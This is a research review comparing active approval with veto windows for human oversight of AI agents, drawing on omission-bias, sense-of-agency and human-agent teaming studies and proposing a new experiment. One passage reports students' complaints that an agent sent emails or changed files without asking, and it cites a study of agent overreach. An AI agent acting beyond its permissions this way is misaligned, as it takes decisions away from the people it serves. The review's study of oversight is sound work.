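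An experiment with more time found no preference for omissions. Gärtner and Sandberg (2017), in *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, had people divide money between themselves and a stranger. In the first round, they could keep 90 Danish kroner and give 10, or split the money so that each got 70. One option's box was already ticked on the screen. Some participants had to press a confirm button to choose that option, and earned nothing from the round if they did nothing. Others could choose it by letting a 40-second timer run out. In both groups, choosing the other option meant ticking its box and clicking a button.

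This is close to comparing active approval with a veto window where people know they have a decision to make and have plenty of time. If people preferred to be selfish by omission, more of them should have taken the 90 kroner when they only had to wait. The difference in how many took it was not statistically significant in this experiment or in two later ones. Gärtner and Sandberg suggest that when people do behave more selfishly by doing nothing, it may be because one option looks recommended, acting takes effort, or they don't realise they have a choice. All three can happen with a veto window at work.

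The results of the two games can be partly reconciled. Nobody could punish the players in Gärtner and Sandberg's experiments, whereas the threat of punishment greatly raised the share of omissions in the other game. Even without that threat, about a quarter of takers in the other game let the clock run out, but many of them may have been slow to decide. In Gärtner and Sandberg's pilot study, which had no time limit, people took about 12 seconds on average and up to 22, so a 15-second limit would have cut some of them off before they had decided.

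The game with punishment is the better comparison for a manager who can be blamed for the agent's mistakes. If she has doubts about an email but wants it sent today, letting the countdown finish may look safer than pressing "Send".

### Does an assigned role remove the difference?

Some of the students who excused John said it wasn't his responsibility to warn Ivan. Some of those who saw no difference between lying and silence said the witness had a duty to tell the truth. If such a duty removes the excuse, people should judge a silent supervisor more harshly than a silent bystander. Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron found in 1996 that the gap between actions and omissions shrinks when a person's role makes them responsible for others.

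Later evidence supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. Yeung and colleagues found signs that the responsibility that comes with a role changes the size of the bias, but only after adjusting for the small number of studies, and different statistical models gave conflicting results.

People's roles may also affect their choices. Scientific American described an online study in which 2,400 people imagined a flu with a 10% chance of killing and a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing. People who played a parent, a doctor or a medical director chose the vaccine more often than those deciding for themselves. Spranca and colleagues had found no reliable difference when people considered a similar medical choice as a doctor, a patient or a health official, but their study had only 48 participants and could easily have missed one.

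Other people's roles also matter. In another experiment by Spranca and colleagues, a bystander lets the police charge the wrong driver. Of 20 people, 9 thought it relevant that the police were responsible for charging the right driver. Only one excused the bystander because a friend had also seen the accident and kept quiet. A manager may therefore get more sympathy if the firm has made its IT department responsible for the agent's mistakes, and less if monitoring the agent's outgoing mail is her job.

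### Is omission bias a mistake?

The medical experiment shows the clearest error. The 48 participants compared doing nothing, which carried a 20% risk of brain damage, with a treatment that replaced this risk with one of 15%. They rated doing nothing higher in 19 of 144 comparisons (13%). When the treatment was the riskier option, they rated it higher in only 3 of 144. One participant who preferred inaction admitted that the treatment was slightly safer, but wrote that "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred". Avoiding blame is a bad reason to choose the riskier option if the goal is to protect the patient.

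Baron and Ritov call this tendency a bias because it keeps people from achieving their own goals. Spranca and colleagues trace it to a useful rule that people apply too broadly. Harmful omissions often come from ignorance, and harmful actions usually take more effort and stronger motives, so it generally makes sense to blame actions more. It is a mistake to keep doing so when knowledge and intent are known to be equal. The rule is also convenient for people who would rather not feel responsible for harm they could easily have prevented.

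Spranca and colleagues doubt that people would make better moral judgments overall if they always treated harmful actions as worse than harmful omissions instead of trying to work out the exceptions, though they concede it is possible. One reason for their doubt is that many of their participants managed well without the distinction.

*The Omission Strategy* argues that people's choices shouldn't be called a "bias", because it makes sense to prefer omissions if others punish them less. That may be a good reason for the person choosing, but it doesn't help the victim. In the game, each taker who let the time run out instead of taking 90 cents cost the owner the last 10 cents.

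An outside observer can reasonably treat the manager's unused veto as weaker evidence of bad intent than a click on "Send", because she may not have seen the notice. This reason mostly disappears if a log shows that she opened the spreadsheet at 2:00.

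## What happens to the sense of agency when a machine carries out the action?

This section turns from other people's judgments of the manager to her own experience of the leak. The sense of agency is the experience of causing an event through one's own action, such as turning on a light by pressing the switch. This sense weakens as a machine does more of the work, but people have some of it even for events they deliberately let happen. The evidence comes from experiments with tones, moving shapes and a flight simulator, not with AI agents.

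### Ratings and temporal binding

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how strongly they feel they caused something. *Sense of Agency*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that this question can seem bizarre when nobody else could have caused it. People may also answer how they think the experimenter wants them to.

Many researchers therefore add an indirect measure, temporal binding. People tend to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. *Decoding time from space* describes the classic method, in which participants watch a rotating pointer and report where it stood when they pressed a key or heard a sound. If the keypress produces the sound about 250 milliseconds (ms) later, they place the keypress later, and the sound earlier, than when either happens alone. Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported this effect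 in 2002. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* recounts that when they instead used magnetic stimulation of the brain to make people move, the interval seemed longer.

Other experiments ask people directly how long the interval was. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had participants supervise a simulated aircraft. One trial went like this:

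1. The aircraft follows its planned path until a red circle marks another aircraft in the way.
2. The participant chooses a new heading, sets it with a scroll wheel and presses a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound confirm the command.
3. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message reports whether the aircraft has avoided the conflict.
4. The participant estimates the time between the button press and the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds.

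A shorter estimate of the delay suggests stronger binding only when compared with a baseline. People misjudge time for many reasons, so an estimate of 1,300 ms for a 1,500 ms delay is weak evidence of binding by itself. *The sense of agency in near and far space* argues that binding is the difference between an active condition and a suitable baseline, and criticises studies that treat the raw error as binding.

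### Does binding measure agency?

That article also calls it a misinterpretation to treat binding as an implicit measure of agency. On a rival view, people perceive any two events as closer together in time if they believe one caused the other, whether or not they acted themselves. *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) supports this view with a virtual-reality experiment in which participants pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it while they did nothing, or saw the button move by itself. Binding was as strong when they watched the hand as when they pressed the button, and weaker when the button moved by itself.

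Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, tried to replicate this experiment but found that people compressed time more when they acted themselves. *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. In an older experiment by the psychologist Marc Buehner, binding was weaker when a machine made participants press the key involuntarily than when they pressed it voluntarily, but it didn't disappear.

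Perceived causation probably produces much of the binding effect, and intention may add to it. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, accept that the dispute is unresolved but still use binding as a proxy for agency, as long as the comparison condition contains the same sequence of events. Some of the experiments below meet that requirement much better than others.

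### Approving a finished manoeuvre

Berberian and colleagues varied how much of the flying task the computer did, using four levels of automation. The computer detected the other aircraft at every level. At the lowest level, the participant did everything else, as in the trial above. At the second, the computer proposed a heading, and the participant set and engaged it. At the third, the computer also set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button to engage it. At the highest, the computer engaged the heading too, and the participant watched.

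The third level is very close to active approval: the machine has finished its work, and nothing happens without a click.

Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory took part, none with particular expertise in flying. With each step up in automation, they judged the interval to be longer and gave lower ratings of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. Approving a finished manoeuvre gave people less of a sense of agency than working it out themselves, but more than watching. The button press was the same at the first three levels, so it can't explain the differences between them, but what participants did before pressing it seems to matter.

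The time estimates may have another explanation, though. Someone who has just worked out a new heading may pay less attention to the passing of time, and the experiment had no separate baseline for each level. Automation also did not reliably change the estimates at the shortest delay. The ratings avoid the timing problem, but each participant gave only one per level, on a scale from 0 to 3.

Participants at the highest level had no way to stop the manoeuvre, so the experiment didn't include a veto window. They might have felt more involved if they could have stopped it. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, a follow-up study, found that operators' sense of control also depends on how reliable the system is.

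### Giving a computer an instruction

The manager's "Send" starts a chain of events that ends in harm. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied a short chain of this kind. In their second experiment, participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a cartoon ghost then moved that way and won or lost 10 points. In some blocks participants chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

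The 47 participants in the analysis showed binding between their keypress and the voice, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement. Whether they had chosen the direction made no difference to the binding, but it made a large difference to their ratings. People who had chosen the direction mostly said that they had caused the movement, while people who had pressed the space bar mostly said that they hadn't, even when they won points. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers can't rely on people to instinctively feel responsible for what they tell a computer to do, and should build in moments for reflection.

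The first experiment, with 35 people in the analysis, had a beep between the keypress and the voice, and a square instead of the ghost. The binding result was much the same. Although the preprint is dated October 2026, this experiment took place under COVID-19 restrictions and its analysis used software from 2022, so its participants probably had no experience with AI agents.

The finding of no binding for the outcome is weaker than it looks, because Didion and colleagues had no baseline in which people merely watched the same events. They adjusted the errors in people's estimates for the length of the interval and tested whether the remainder differed from zero. Such an adjustment normally centres the errors on zero, so if people judge one interval as too short, another has to come out as too long. In the second experiment, the averages were 42 ms too short for the first interval and 31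 ms too long for the second. This is good evidence that binding was weaker for the movement than for the voice, but it does not show that the movement had no binding. The second interval also began with the computer's voice rather than the participant's keypress, so they did not measure binding across the whole chain.

Still, research on pairs of people points the same way. In *Action and perception in social contexts*, on which Didion and colleagues modelled their first experiment, one person pressed a button to signal another person to press a second button. The first person showed binding for the second person's action but not for its effect. People also have a weaker sense of agency when they give orders than when they act themselves, according to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of work on human–agent interaction.

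### Letting something happen

*Something from nothing* (Weller, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can feel that they caused something by doing nothing. The experiment used a virtual pinball machine that worked like a very short veto window. An arrow showed whether the machine was about to launch the ball left or right. If the participant pressed a key in time, the ball went the other way. Otherwise, it went where the arrow pointed. The time limit started at 1.5 seconds and then adjusted to each participant's reaction times.

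The 33 participants in the analysis saw a coloured rectangle indicating whether they had to press a key, had to refrain or could choose. Afterwards they rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they felt they had caused the ball to move. The average rating was 76.5 when they had chosen to press and 57.7 when they had chosen not to. It was 17.9 when they had been told not to press, which was not reliably different from the rating when the machine launched the ball without any input.

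In a second experiment, 34 people watched a rotating clock hand and chose whether to press a key. Pressing it produced one tone, and waiting long enough produced another. Compared with tones they couldn't control, they perceived the tone as 73 ms earlier after a keypress and 23 ms earlier after deciding not to press. Inaction therefore produced binding, but less than a third as much as action did.

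Timing could explain part of that gap, because people knew exactly when to expect the tone after a keypress but had to guess when they waited. Weller and colleagues therefore returned to the pinball machine for their third experiment and added a progress bar, making it the experiment most like a countdown. Participants announced at the start whether they would press the key. If they had chosen not to, the bar filled, a click sounded and the ball went in the default direction. In the baseline, the bar, click and launch were the same, but participants had no choice.

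In two runs of this experiment, people again judged the interval before the launch to be shorter when they had chosen not to press the key than in the baseline. The effect was small and, in each run, statistically significant at only one of three delays (400 ms in the first run and 700 ms in the second). In the second run, people judged the 700 ms delay to last 608 ms on average in the baseline, 565 ms after choosing not to press and 484 ms after pressing. Inaction and the baseline differed only in the choice, so this is some of the better evidence that intention contributes to binding.

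The size of the gap in ratings is uncertain. Ratings were higher when people pressed the key than when they chose not to, by 19 points in the first experiment, 64 in the second, and 24 and 36 in the two runs of the third. The second experiment used a clock, and the screen gave no sign of what would happen by default or when, which may explain its much larger gap. If so, a veto notice with wording such as "this email goes to 200 customers at 2:01" should leave people feeling more involved than one without those details, but nobody has tested this.

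All of these participants knew that they had a decision to make. Weller and colleagues consider the objection that people who didn't press the key may have made no decision at all. They think this unlikely, because participants followed the instructions when the rectangle told them what to do. In a real veto window, it is quite likely that someone who doesn't respond never made a decision. A manager who reads the notice and lets the countdown finish resembles the participants who chose not to press, but no participant was in the position of a manager who misses the notice because she is at lunch. The closest comparison is with the trials in which people had no choice, and in those they felt little or no agency.

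### Pressing "stop"

If a veto works, the result of pressing "Stop" is that nothing happens. *To prevent means to know* (Pfister, Tonn and colleagues, 2021) compared actions that prevent an outcome with actions that produce one. In one part of the experiment, pressing a key produced a neutral tone. In another, unpleasant white noise followed unless the participant pressed the key. A filling bar showed when to press.

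The 93 people in the analysis felt just as responsible for preventing the noise as for causing the tone, but binding differed. Because a prevented noise can't be timed, Pfister and colleagues measured binding by how much later than in a baseline people placed their own keypress. The shift was 27 ms when the key caused a tone and about 5 ms when it prevented the noise, which was not reliably different from zero. Two smaller experiments had similar results. For half of the participants in the main experiment, the clock hand turned blue to confirm that no noise would follow, but this made no difference to binding.

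Le and colleagues also had participants stop something, but in their experiment a machine could sometimes stop it too. Participants pressed the space bar to stop a growing circle before it turned red. If it turned red, they lost the maximum number of points. They worked alone in some blocks, and in others they had a partner called Bobby, a smiling emoji that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program set to respond on 30% of trials.

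The analysis covered only trials in which the participant pressed the key, so the action and its result were the same with and without Bobby. People still felt less in control when Bobby could also act. On a scale from 1 to 100, their ratings fell from 68.7 to 63.5 in the first experiment, with 123 people, and from 71.6 to 62.0 in the second, with 102. When Bobby was on the screen but could only watch, ratings stayed about the same as when people worked alone.

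Binding moved in the opposite direction and was stronger with Bobby. Participants held down the space bar to reproduce the interval between the tone that followed their keypress and the moment the circle changed colour. In the first experiment, they reproduced 98% of the interval's true length when alone and 91% with Bobby, compared with 110% when they watched the circle stop by itself. In the second, they reproduced 89% alone and 84% with Bobby. Le and colleagues suggest that pressing the key was more of a choice when participants could have left it to Bobby.

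The fall in ratings is much better established than the rise in binding. Across both experiments, the data on ratings are over 1,000 times as likely if Bobby makes a difference as if he doesn't. For binding, the ratio is only about 3. In the second experiment, binding was not reliably stronger when Bobby could act than when he only watched. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* reports that the psychologists Obhi and Hall had earlier found no binding at all when people shared a task with a computer, even when they knew they had produced the outcome themselves.

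Researchers disagree about what kind of partner lowers people's ratings of their own sense of agency. Francesca Ciardo and colleagues found in 2020 that a robot lowered them but a mechanical pump didn't, and concluded that the partner has to seem to have intentions. In Burke's thesis experiments, reported in *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, people felt less control with any partner, including one described as a preprogrammed computer. Either way, an AI model that checks the agent's actions could well have this effect. A manager who knows that the model might have blocked an email anyway may feel less in control when she presses "Stop" herself.

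### Approving, staying silent and stopping compared

People report a stronger sense of agency when they press a button than when they deliberately don't press one. That favours active approval if the aim is for the manager to feel that the email was her doing. But having a choice matters about as much as pressing the button. In the first pinball experiment, the average rating was 46.8 when people had to press the key and 57.7 when they freely chose not to, though the difference could be due to chance. Participants who pressed the space bar without knowing where the ghost would go also felt they had caused little.

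A manager who clicks "Send" fifty times a day without reading is in a similar position. She may well feel less agency over the leak than a colleague who read a veto notice, thought about it and let the countdown finish. Active approval probably has the largest advantage when the person knows what she is approving and could realistically say no.

Both binding and the ratings suggest that people feel less agency when they deliberately stay silent than when they act, but still feel some. The two measures differ for "Stop". People readily say that they prevented something, but there is no sign of binding if nothing follows. Le and colleagues did find binding when stopping the circle produced a tone and a change of colour, so binding may require a visible result. The blue clock hand suggests that a simple confirmation isn't enough, although it signalled only that the noise wouldn't come.

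Binding can't be assumed to measure the same thing as the ratings with less bias. Berberian and colleagues found that the two were closely related, with an average correlation of −0.84 between interval estimates and ratings. However, each participant's correlation was calculated from only four data points, and both measures changed steadily with automation, so a strong correlation was almost guaranteed. Weller and colleagues mostly found no reliable correlation between people's ratings and their binding.

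Ratings of agency are a better guide to felt responsibility than binding is. In the first pinball experiment, people who reported more agency also said they felt more responsible for what they had done or not done. Binding also concerns intervals of a few seconds at most, whereas the manager may not learn about the leak until a customer calls the next morning.

A pinball rolling left instead of right doesn't hurt anyone, but Weller and colleagues expect people to feel more agency over inaction when the choice is a moral one. However, they also note that studies of good and bad outcomes conflict, with some finding more agency for good outcomes, some for bad ones, and some no difference. The manager could also be fully aware that she caused the leak without feeling guilty, since the sense of agency is about who made something happen, not who is to blame.

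## Do people feel less responsible for a harm they failed to veto?

People probably do feel less responsible, but no known experiment has tested this directly with an AI agent. A direct test would have some people approve a harmful action and others fail to veto it, then ask both groups how responsible they felt. The available evidence comes from research on omissions, laboratory tasks like the pinball machine, and a few studies of people who oversee simulated AI systems. It suggests that someone who knowingly lets a countdown run out feels somewhat less responsible than someone who clicks "Send". The gap is probably much larger for someone who never saw the notice.

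Researchers who study permissions for AI agents have asked people about feelings other than responsibility. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants dealt with 18 actions by an agent, 7 of which went further than they should have, and then rated five statements about effort, doubt, control, understanding and whether they would use the interface with a real assistant.

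### The closest experiments

The nearest thing to a veto over an agent's decisions is a small experiment by van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*. Seven health professionals sorted patients in a simulated pandemic, sending each one to intensive care, to a general ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. The professionals worked with a computer agent in three ways:

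- The agent gave advice, and the human made every decision.
- The agent divided the patients between itself and the human, who could overrule the division and take patients back.
- The agent decided about every patient, and the human could only watch.

In the second arrangement, the agent's decisions went through unless the human stepped in, which resembles a veto window without a fixed countdown. Participants rated the statement "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients" on a five-point scale. The average was 4.58 when they made every decision and 4.16 when they could take patients back. They felt least responsible when they could only watch.

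These numbers are weak evidence. A technical fault left only six of the seven people using the second arrangement, so the drop from 4.58 to 4.16 amounts to two or three people answering one point lower. Everyone also used the arrangements in the same order, and in the first one they made the decisions themselves instead of approving the agent's.

The interviews are more informative. The professionals felt responsible only for their own decisions, even though the researchers had told them they were responsible for the agent's behaviour. One deliberately left patients with the agent to get them care sooner. Two left patients with it without reading its explanations because reading them took too long.

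*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) reports a larger experiment with a similar set-up. Its 72 participants supervised two firefighting agents, one that gave them 71% of the decisions and one that gave them only 19%. The agents kept the rest, but participants could always take a decision back. Participants rated how morally responsible they and the agents were, but Verhagen and colleagues combined that rating with four other measures into a single score of human control, equal to the lowest of the five. The score was higher with the agent that handed over more decisions, but we can learn little from it about responsibility in particular.

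Two other results are more relevant to veto windows. Participants took back more decisions when the agents spelled out the possible consequences, and some gave human responsibility as their reason. Only 53% noticed any difference between the two agents. If people can overlook a difference that large, some users may not remember whether their agent needed their approval or would act unless they objected.

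The pinball experiment is closer to a timed veto, though it involved no AI or harm. Weller and colleagues asked participants who had caused the ball to move and how responsible they felt for their own action or inaction. People felt more responsible when they pressed the key than when they didn't, and more responsible when they chose freely than when they followed an instruction. However, feeling responsible for not pressing a key isn't quite the same as feeling responsible for where the ball went. A manager might accept responsibility for ignoring the notice and still hold the agent responsible for the leak.

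### Why silence may weigh less

Omission bias is the most obvious reason to expect people to feel less responsible for a harm they failed to veto than for one they approved. But most of the evidence for it comes from people judging someone else, such as the tennis player who kept quiet about the salad dressing, and some causes of the bias don't apply when people judge themselves.

People probably feel that they did less to cause a harm they failed to veto than one they approved. If an agent emails the wrong file, a manager who missed the chance to veto it can tell herself that the email would have gone out without her, while a manager who approved it can say only that the agent chose the file.

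The explanation based on intent applies less well to how she judges herself, because she knows what she saw even if nobody else does. But if a customer calls the next morning, she may no longer be sure whether she noticed the extra column, and it is easier to believe she didn't after a missed veto than after a click. Still, the average bias of 0.45 standard deviations in the 2022 meta-analysis is not an estimate of how much less responsible she would feel.

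People may also feel less responsible because they treat the computer as the one who acted. Cummings (2006) argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that an interface can become a "moral buffer", a psychological distance between people and the harm they do through it. One part of the buffer is physical distance. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. By Cummings's account, 70% refused when they could see the person, but only 35% when the person was out of sight. The other part is a tendency to treat the computer as an agent with a will of its own. In interviews that Cummings cites, 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors.

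One of Cummings's examples involves a real veto window. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, but they had too little training and their displays were confusing. Cummings presents the case as a design failure with an ethical side and doesn't report how responsible the operators felt.

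Another of her examples, APACHE, involves no veto. It is a hospital tool that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Cummings worries that doctors who follow its advice could come to feel that the computer had decided to end life support. These doctors would still have to act on the advice, much as the manager has to press "Send". Milgram's participants also gave the shocks themselves. So a moral buffer can form under active approval too. Cummings offers an argument rather than a measured effect, and that argument doesn't establish that a veto window strengthens the buffer.

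### Why the difference may be small

A duty to watch could close the gap. If the manager's job is to stop bad emails, letting one through is a failure at that job, and she may feel as responsible for it as for approving one. People seem to excuse omissions less when someone's role made them responsible, although the evidence is weak. The triage experiment suggests that assigning the duty isn't enough, since the professionals knew they were responsible for the agent and still didn't feel responsible for its decisions. However, a short briefing in a simulation creates a weaker duty than a real job does, and the professionals wouldn't have to answer for a patient's death afterwards.

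The manager also started the agent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar case in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, in which the head of a research group has an agent handle dozens of messages an hour. Reviewing each one would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They argue that her main duty is therefore to set its rules beforehand and to inspect and revise them afterwards. If something goes wrong, she has to answer for it even if she wasn't at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier.

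That claim is about what people owe, and they may not feel that they owe it. The health professionals had filled in a questionnaire about their values, such as whether to give priority to younger patients, and the agent used their answers to make decisions. Some noticed that it followed their values, but none felt that the questionnaire had given them control. Van der Waa and colleagues think this also made them feel less responsible for the agent's decisions.

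The gap may also be small because people feel little responsibility even when they approve an action. Clicking "Send" releases something the agent has prepared, and the effects come later, through other systems. In the ghost experiment by Didion and colleagues, people who pressed a key without choosing the direction mostly said that they hadn't caused the movement. A manager who approves whatever the agent proposes might say the same. If so, she would feel little responsibility under either design.

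### A click without a real alternative

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how responsible people feel when they have to click but have little to choose from. The analysis covered 274 people, who each oversaw an autonomous delivery drone through ten emergencies:

1. The participant watches a video from the drone. After 30 seconds, a sound signals an emergency.
2. Ten seconds later, the video stops and six possible actions appear.
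3. A simulated AI greys out the actions it considers unsafe. Depending on the group, this leaves six, four, two or one to choose from.
4. The participant has seven seconds to select an action or reject them all.

In the first nine emergencies, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one. They then rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

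People with a single option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, but people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. Overall, the number of options had a large effect, accounting for about 36% of the variation when all the answers were ranked from lowest to highest (H = 98.87).

The single-option group could still reject the action, and did so in 22 of 700 decisions (about 3%). Rejections were rare in every group. The paper's results add up to 50 rejections in total, but its discussion gives 44. Faas and colleagues suggest that people seldom rejected everything because that couldn't resolve the emergency, and they call this a "pseudo-choice". The single-option group also saw less of a causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they knew less about it.

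Earlier crashes may also explain part of the effect. The single option was always correct in the first nine rounds, so people who accepted it had no crashes until the last one. People with more options made more mistakes along the way. The rating came after all ten rounds, so some of them may have been thinking of an earlier crash that was their fault. Asking about the last crash separately would have helped, since that one was unavoidable in every group.

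It is unclear whether the single-option group held the AI more responsible. According to the abstract, judgments about the AI didn't differ between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference (H = 11.35, p < .01), which lay between the one-option and six-option groups. By the same calculation as before, the number of options accounts for only about 4% of the variation in these rankings. The experiment is good evidence that people felt less responsible themselves, but much weaker evidence about whether they shifted the responsibility to the AI.

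Everyone in this experiment had to select an action, so it didn't test whether staying silent feels different from approving. But it does suggest that requiring a click may not make people feel responsible if they see no real alternative. How far this applies to the price list depends on what happens if the manager presses "Cancel". Normally the email just waits, which is a real alternative. If her boss has promised the customers a list by 2:00 and the approval box has no way to change the attachment, she is closer to the overseer with one option. She might then feel less responsible for clicking "Send" than a colleague who could easily have stopped the countdown and chose not to.

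### Do people sense how much they contribute?

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer compared three versions of a person's share in an outcome. Theoretical responsibility is the share that the ResQu formula predicts for a perfectly rational person. Measured responsibility is the share calculated from what people actually did. Subjective responsibility is how much people thought they had contributed. In two laboratory experiments, participants classified things with help from automated systems of varying quality.

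The predictions correlated strongly with people's behaviour and with their own ratings. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system, who relied on it less than they should have and so took on a larger share than was optimal. Otherwise, people seem to have a fair sense of how much they add to a machine's work.

The formula gives a manager who reads every notice the same share under active approval and a veto window. If felt responsibility depended only on influence, she would feel equally responsible under both, and she would feel little responsibility under either if the agent were far better than she is at spotting the wrong file. But Douer and Meyer varied how good the systems were, not whether people had to act or could stay silent. Their findings also concern a share averaged over many decisions, and felt responsibility for a single leak to 200 customers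 may be quite different.

Other people may not judge responsibility the same way. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applied the model to operators who followed the indications of a highly reliable alarm system. The operators contributed nothing according to the formula, but senior management saw them as much more responsible.

### Deliberate silence, unread notices and absence

"Failed to veto" covers three situations, and only two of them have a counterpart under active approval.

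| The manager at 2:00 | Active approval | Veto window |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the notice and sees the supplier column | Clicks "Send" anyway | Lets the countdown finish |
| Is at her desk but doesn't read the notice | Clicks "Send" without reading | Lets the countdown finish without knowing what it is for |
| Is at lunch | The email waits | The email goes out |

When she knows what is in the file, approving the action and choosing not to veto it are both deliberate decisions. The pinball experiment suggests that staying silent would feel less like her own doing than approving, but still clearly hers. Knowing that suppliers' prices are about to leak might shrink that difference, because she may find it harder to use her silence as an excuse when the harm is obvious, or widen it, because she may have more reason to want one.

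If she doesn't read the notice, she never decides anything about the file. She may blame herself for not paying attention, but that is different from feeling that she sent the prices out. Trust is one cause of inattention. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study in which people who trusted a self-driving system more were less likely to stay aware of their surroundings. A manager whose agent has sent a hundred flawless emails may likewise stop looking at the notices, and afterwards feel that the agent let her down.

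The fair comparison for an unread notice is an approval given without reading the request. In both cases she knew nothing about the supplier column, but with the approval she would have to explain why she clicked. Whether people feel responsible for a click they made out of habit is an open question. They might feel worse about it than about an unread notice, because they clearly had the email in front of them, or they might barely remember clicking.

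While the manager is at lunch, she has no choice to make, like the pinball players who were told not to press the key and felt hardly any agency. Unlike them, she could have stayed at her desk or paused the agent before leaving. By Baum and colleagues' standard, she still has to answer for the leak. But she would have to trace it back to a decision she made before the email existed, and that decision may have seemed harmless.

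*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes "delegation regret" among students who used a general-purpose agent. The students mostly rated the agent's work highly, but some were unhappy that it had sent emails or changed files without asking. Their complaint was about permission, so it isn't evidence that they felt responsible. If anything, the complaint puts the responsibility on the agent.

The overseer's absence matters more for the choice of design than the difference between clicking and staying silent, because only a veto window lets harms through while the overseer is away. People could therefore feel less responsible, on average, for the harmful emails that get out under a veto window, even if omission bias had no effect on their feelings.

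### An experiment that could settle it

The simplest experiment would show everyone a harmful email, give half of them an approval box and the other half a countdown to veto it, and ask those who let it through to rate how responsible they feel. This design has a serious flaw, because a difference in ratings could come from differences between the people being compared rather than from how they let the email through. If 10% approved the email and 40% failed to veto it, for example, the approvers would be an unusually careless or ruthless tenth of their group, while the people who didn't veto it would be fairly ordinary.

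One way around this is to use an action that nearly everyone would let run, and to leave the harm to chance:

1. Participants start an agent that proposes a payment for another participant. It has a three-in-four chance of earning that person $4 and a one-in-four chance of costing them $4.
2. Everyone sees the same notice and has to answer a simple question about it correctly, which checks their attention. They then have 60 seconds.
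3. Chance decides the default. For half of the participants, the payment runs only if they press "Approve". For the other half, it runs unless they press "Stop".
4. A random draw settles whether the other person gains or loses.
5. Participants whose payment ran and caused a loss rate how responsible they feel for the loss and, separately, for their own decision.
6. They can then give up some of their own earnings to make up for the loss.

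The proposal is worth $2 to the other person on average, so most people in both groups should let it run, though the researchers would have to check this. Detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations with 80% power requires about 80 losses per group. Only a quarter of the payments go wrong, so each group needs at least 320 participants. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would require nearly 400 losses and about 1,600 participants per group.

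Other groups could get the countdown while busy with a task that hides the notice, or while out of the room. Including a group that can only watch the agent would show how much the possibility of a veto adds to people's sense of responsibility. Telling half of each group that overseeing the agent is their job would test whether an assigned duty removes the difference in how responsible people feel. A second version of the experiment should replace bad luck with a mistake that participants could have spotted in the notice, because people may excuse themselves more easily for an unlucky draw than for overlooking a supplier column.

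The ratings should come after a more neutral question. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* ended with a list of the actions that had run, and participants marked each as fine, not what they wanted, or unsure. Starting with this task would show whether people disown an action before anyone mentions responsibility.

The offer to repair the loss matters because people give up nothing when they rate their own responsibility. People who stayed silent might rate themselves less responsible than those who had approved, yet pay just as much. The veto window would then have changed how they describe the harm but not what they do about it. If they also paid less, a firm would have a practical reason to worry, because a manager who feels that the agent was responsible for the leak may be slower to call the customers.

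## Do other people and the law blame them less?

Other people probably blame someone only a little less for failing to veto a harm than for approving it. When a machine and its human supervisor both fail, observers often blame the supervisor more than the machine, even if the supervisor had little chance of preventing the harm. The law has no general rule about missed vetoes, and the closest rules, on silence and consent, each cover a narrow situation.

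### Harm by switching and harm by waiting

Siegel, Crockett and Dolan (2017), in *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences*, had people judge choices quite similar to active approval and a veto window. In each, a "decider" could earn more money by giving an anonymous victim more electric shocks. The screen highlighted a default option, which took effect unless the decider pressed a key within a time limit to switch to the alternative. If the default was the more harmful option, the decider caused the extra harm by doing nothing, like a manager who lets a veto window run out. If the default was the less harmful option, the decider had to press the key to cause the extra harm, which is closer to clicking "Send". The amount of harm was the same in both cases.

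Two groups of 40 people in London rated the choices from 0 (blameworthy) to 1 (praiseworthy). The researchers told them that the deciders were earlier participants, but a computer model had generated the choices. Both groups gave slightly harsher ratings when the harm came from switching, by 0.060 in the first study and 0.046 in the second. Each extra shock lowered the ratings of the more ruthless deciders by about 0.03, so switching added about as much blame as one and a half to two extra shocks.

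People in the first group knew they could get shocks because of another participant's decisions, and they still judged inaction less harshly than action. The owners in DeScioli and colleagues' game, who had lost their money, were less forgiving of inaction. A supplier whose prices have leaked may also be less forgiving.

People blamed inaction less than action, and the decider's character made no reliable difference to the size of that gap. People also gave more praise, by about 0.06, for sparing the victim by switching away from the default than for leaving a kinder default in place. A manager who presses "Stop" in time may therefore get more credit than one who declines to approve the same email, although both keep the prices inside the firm.

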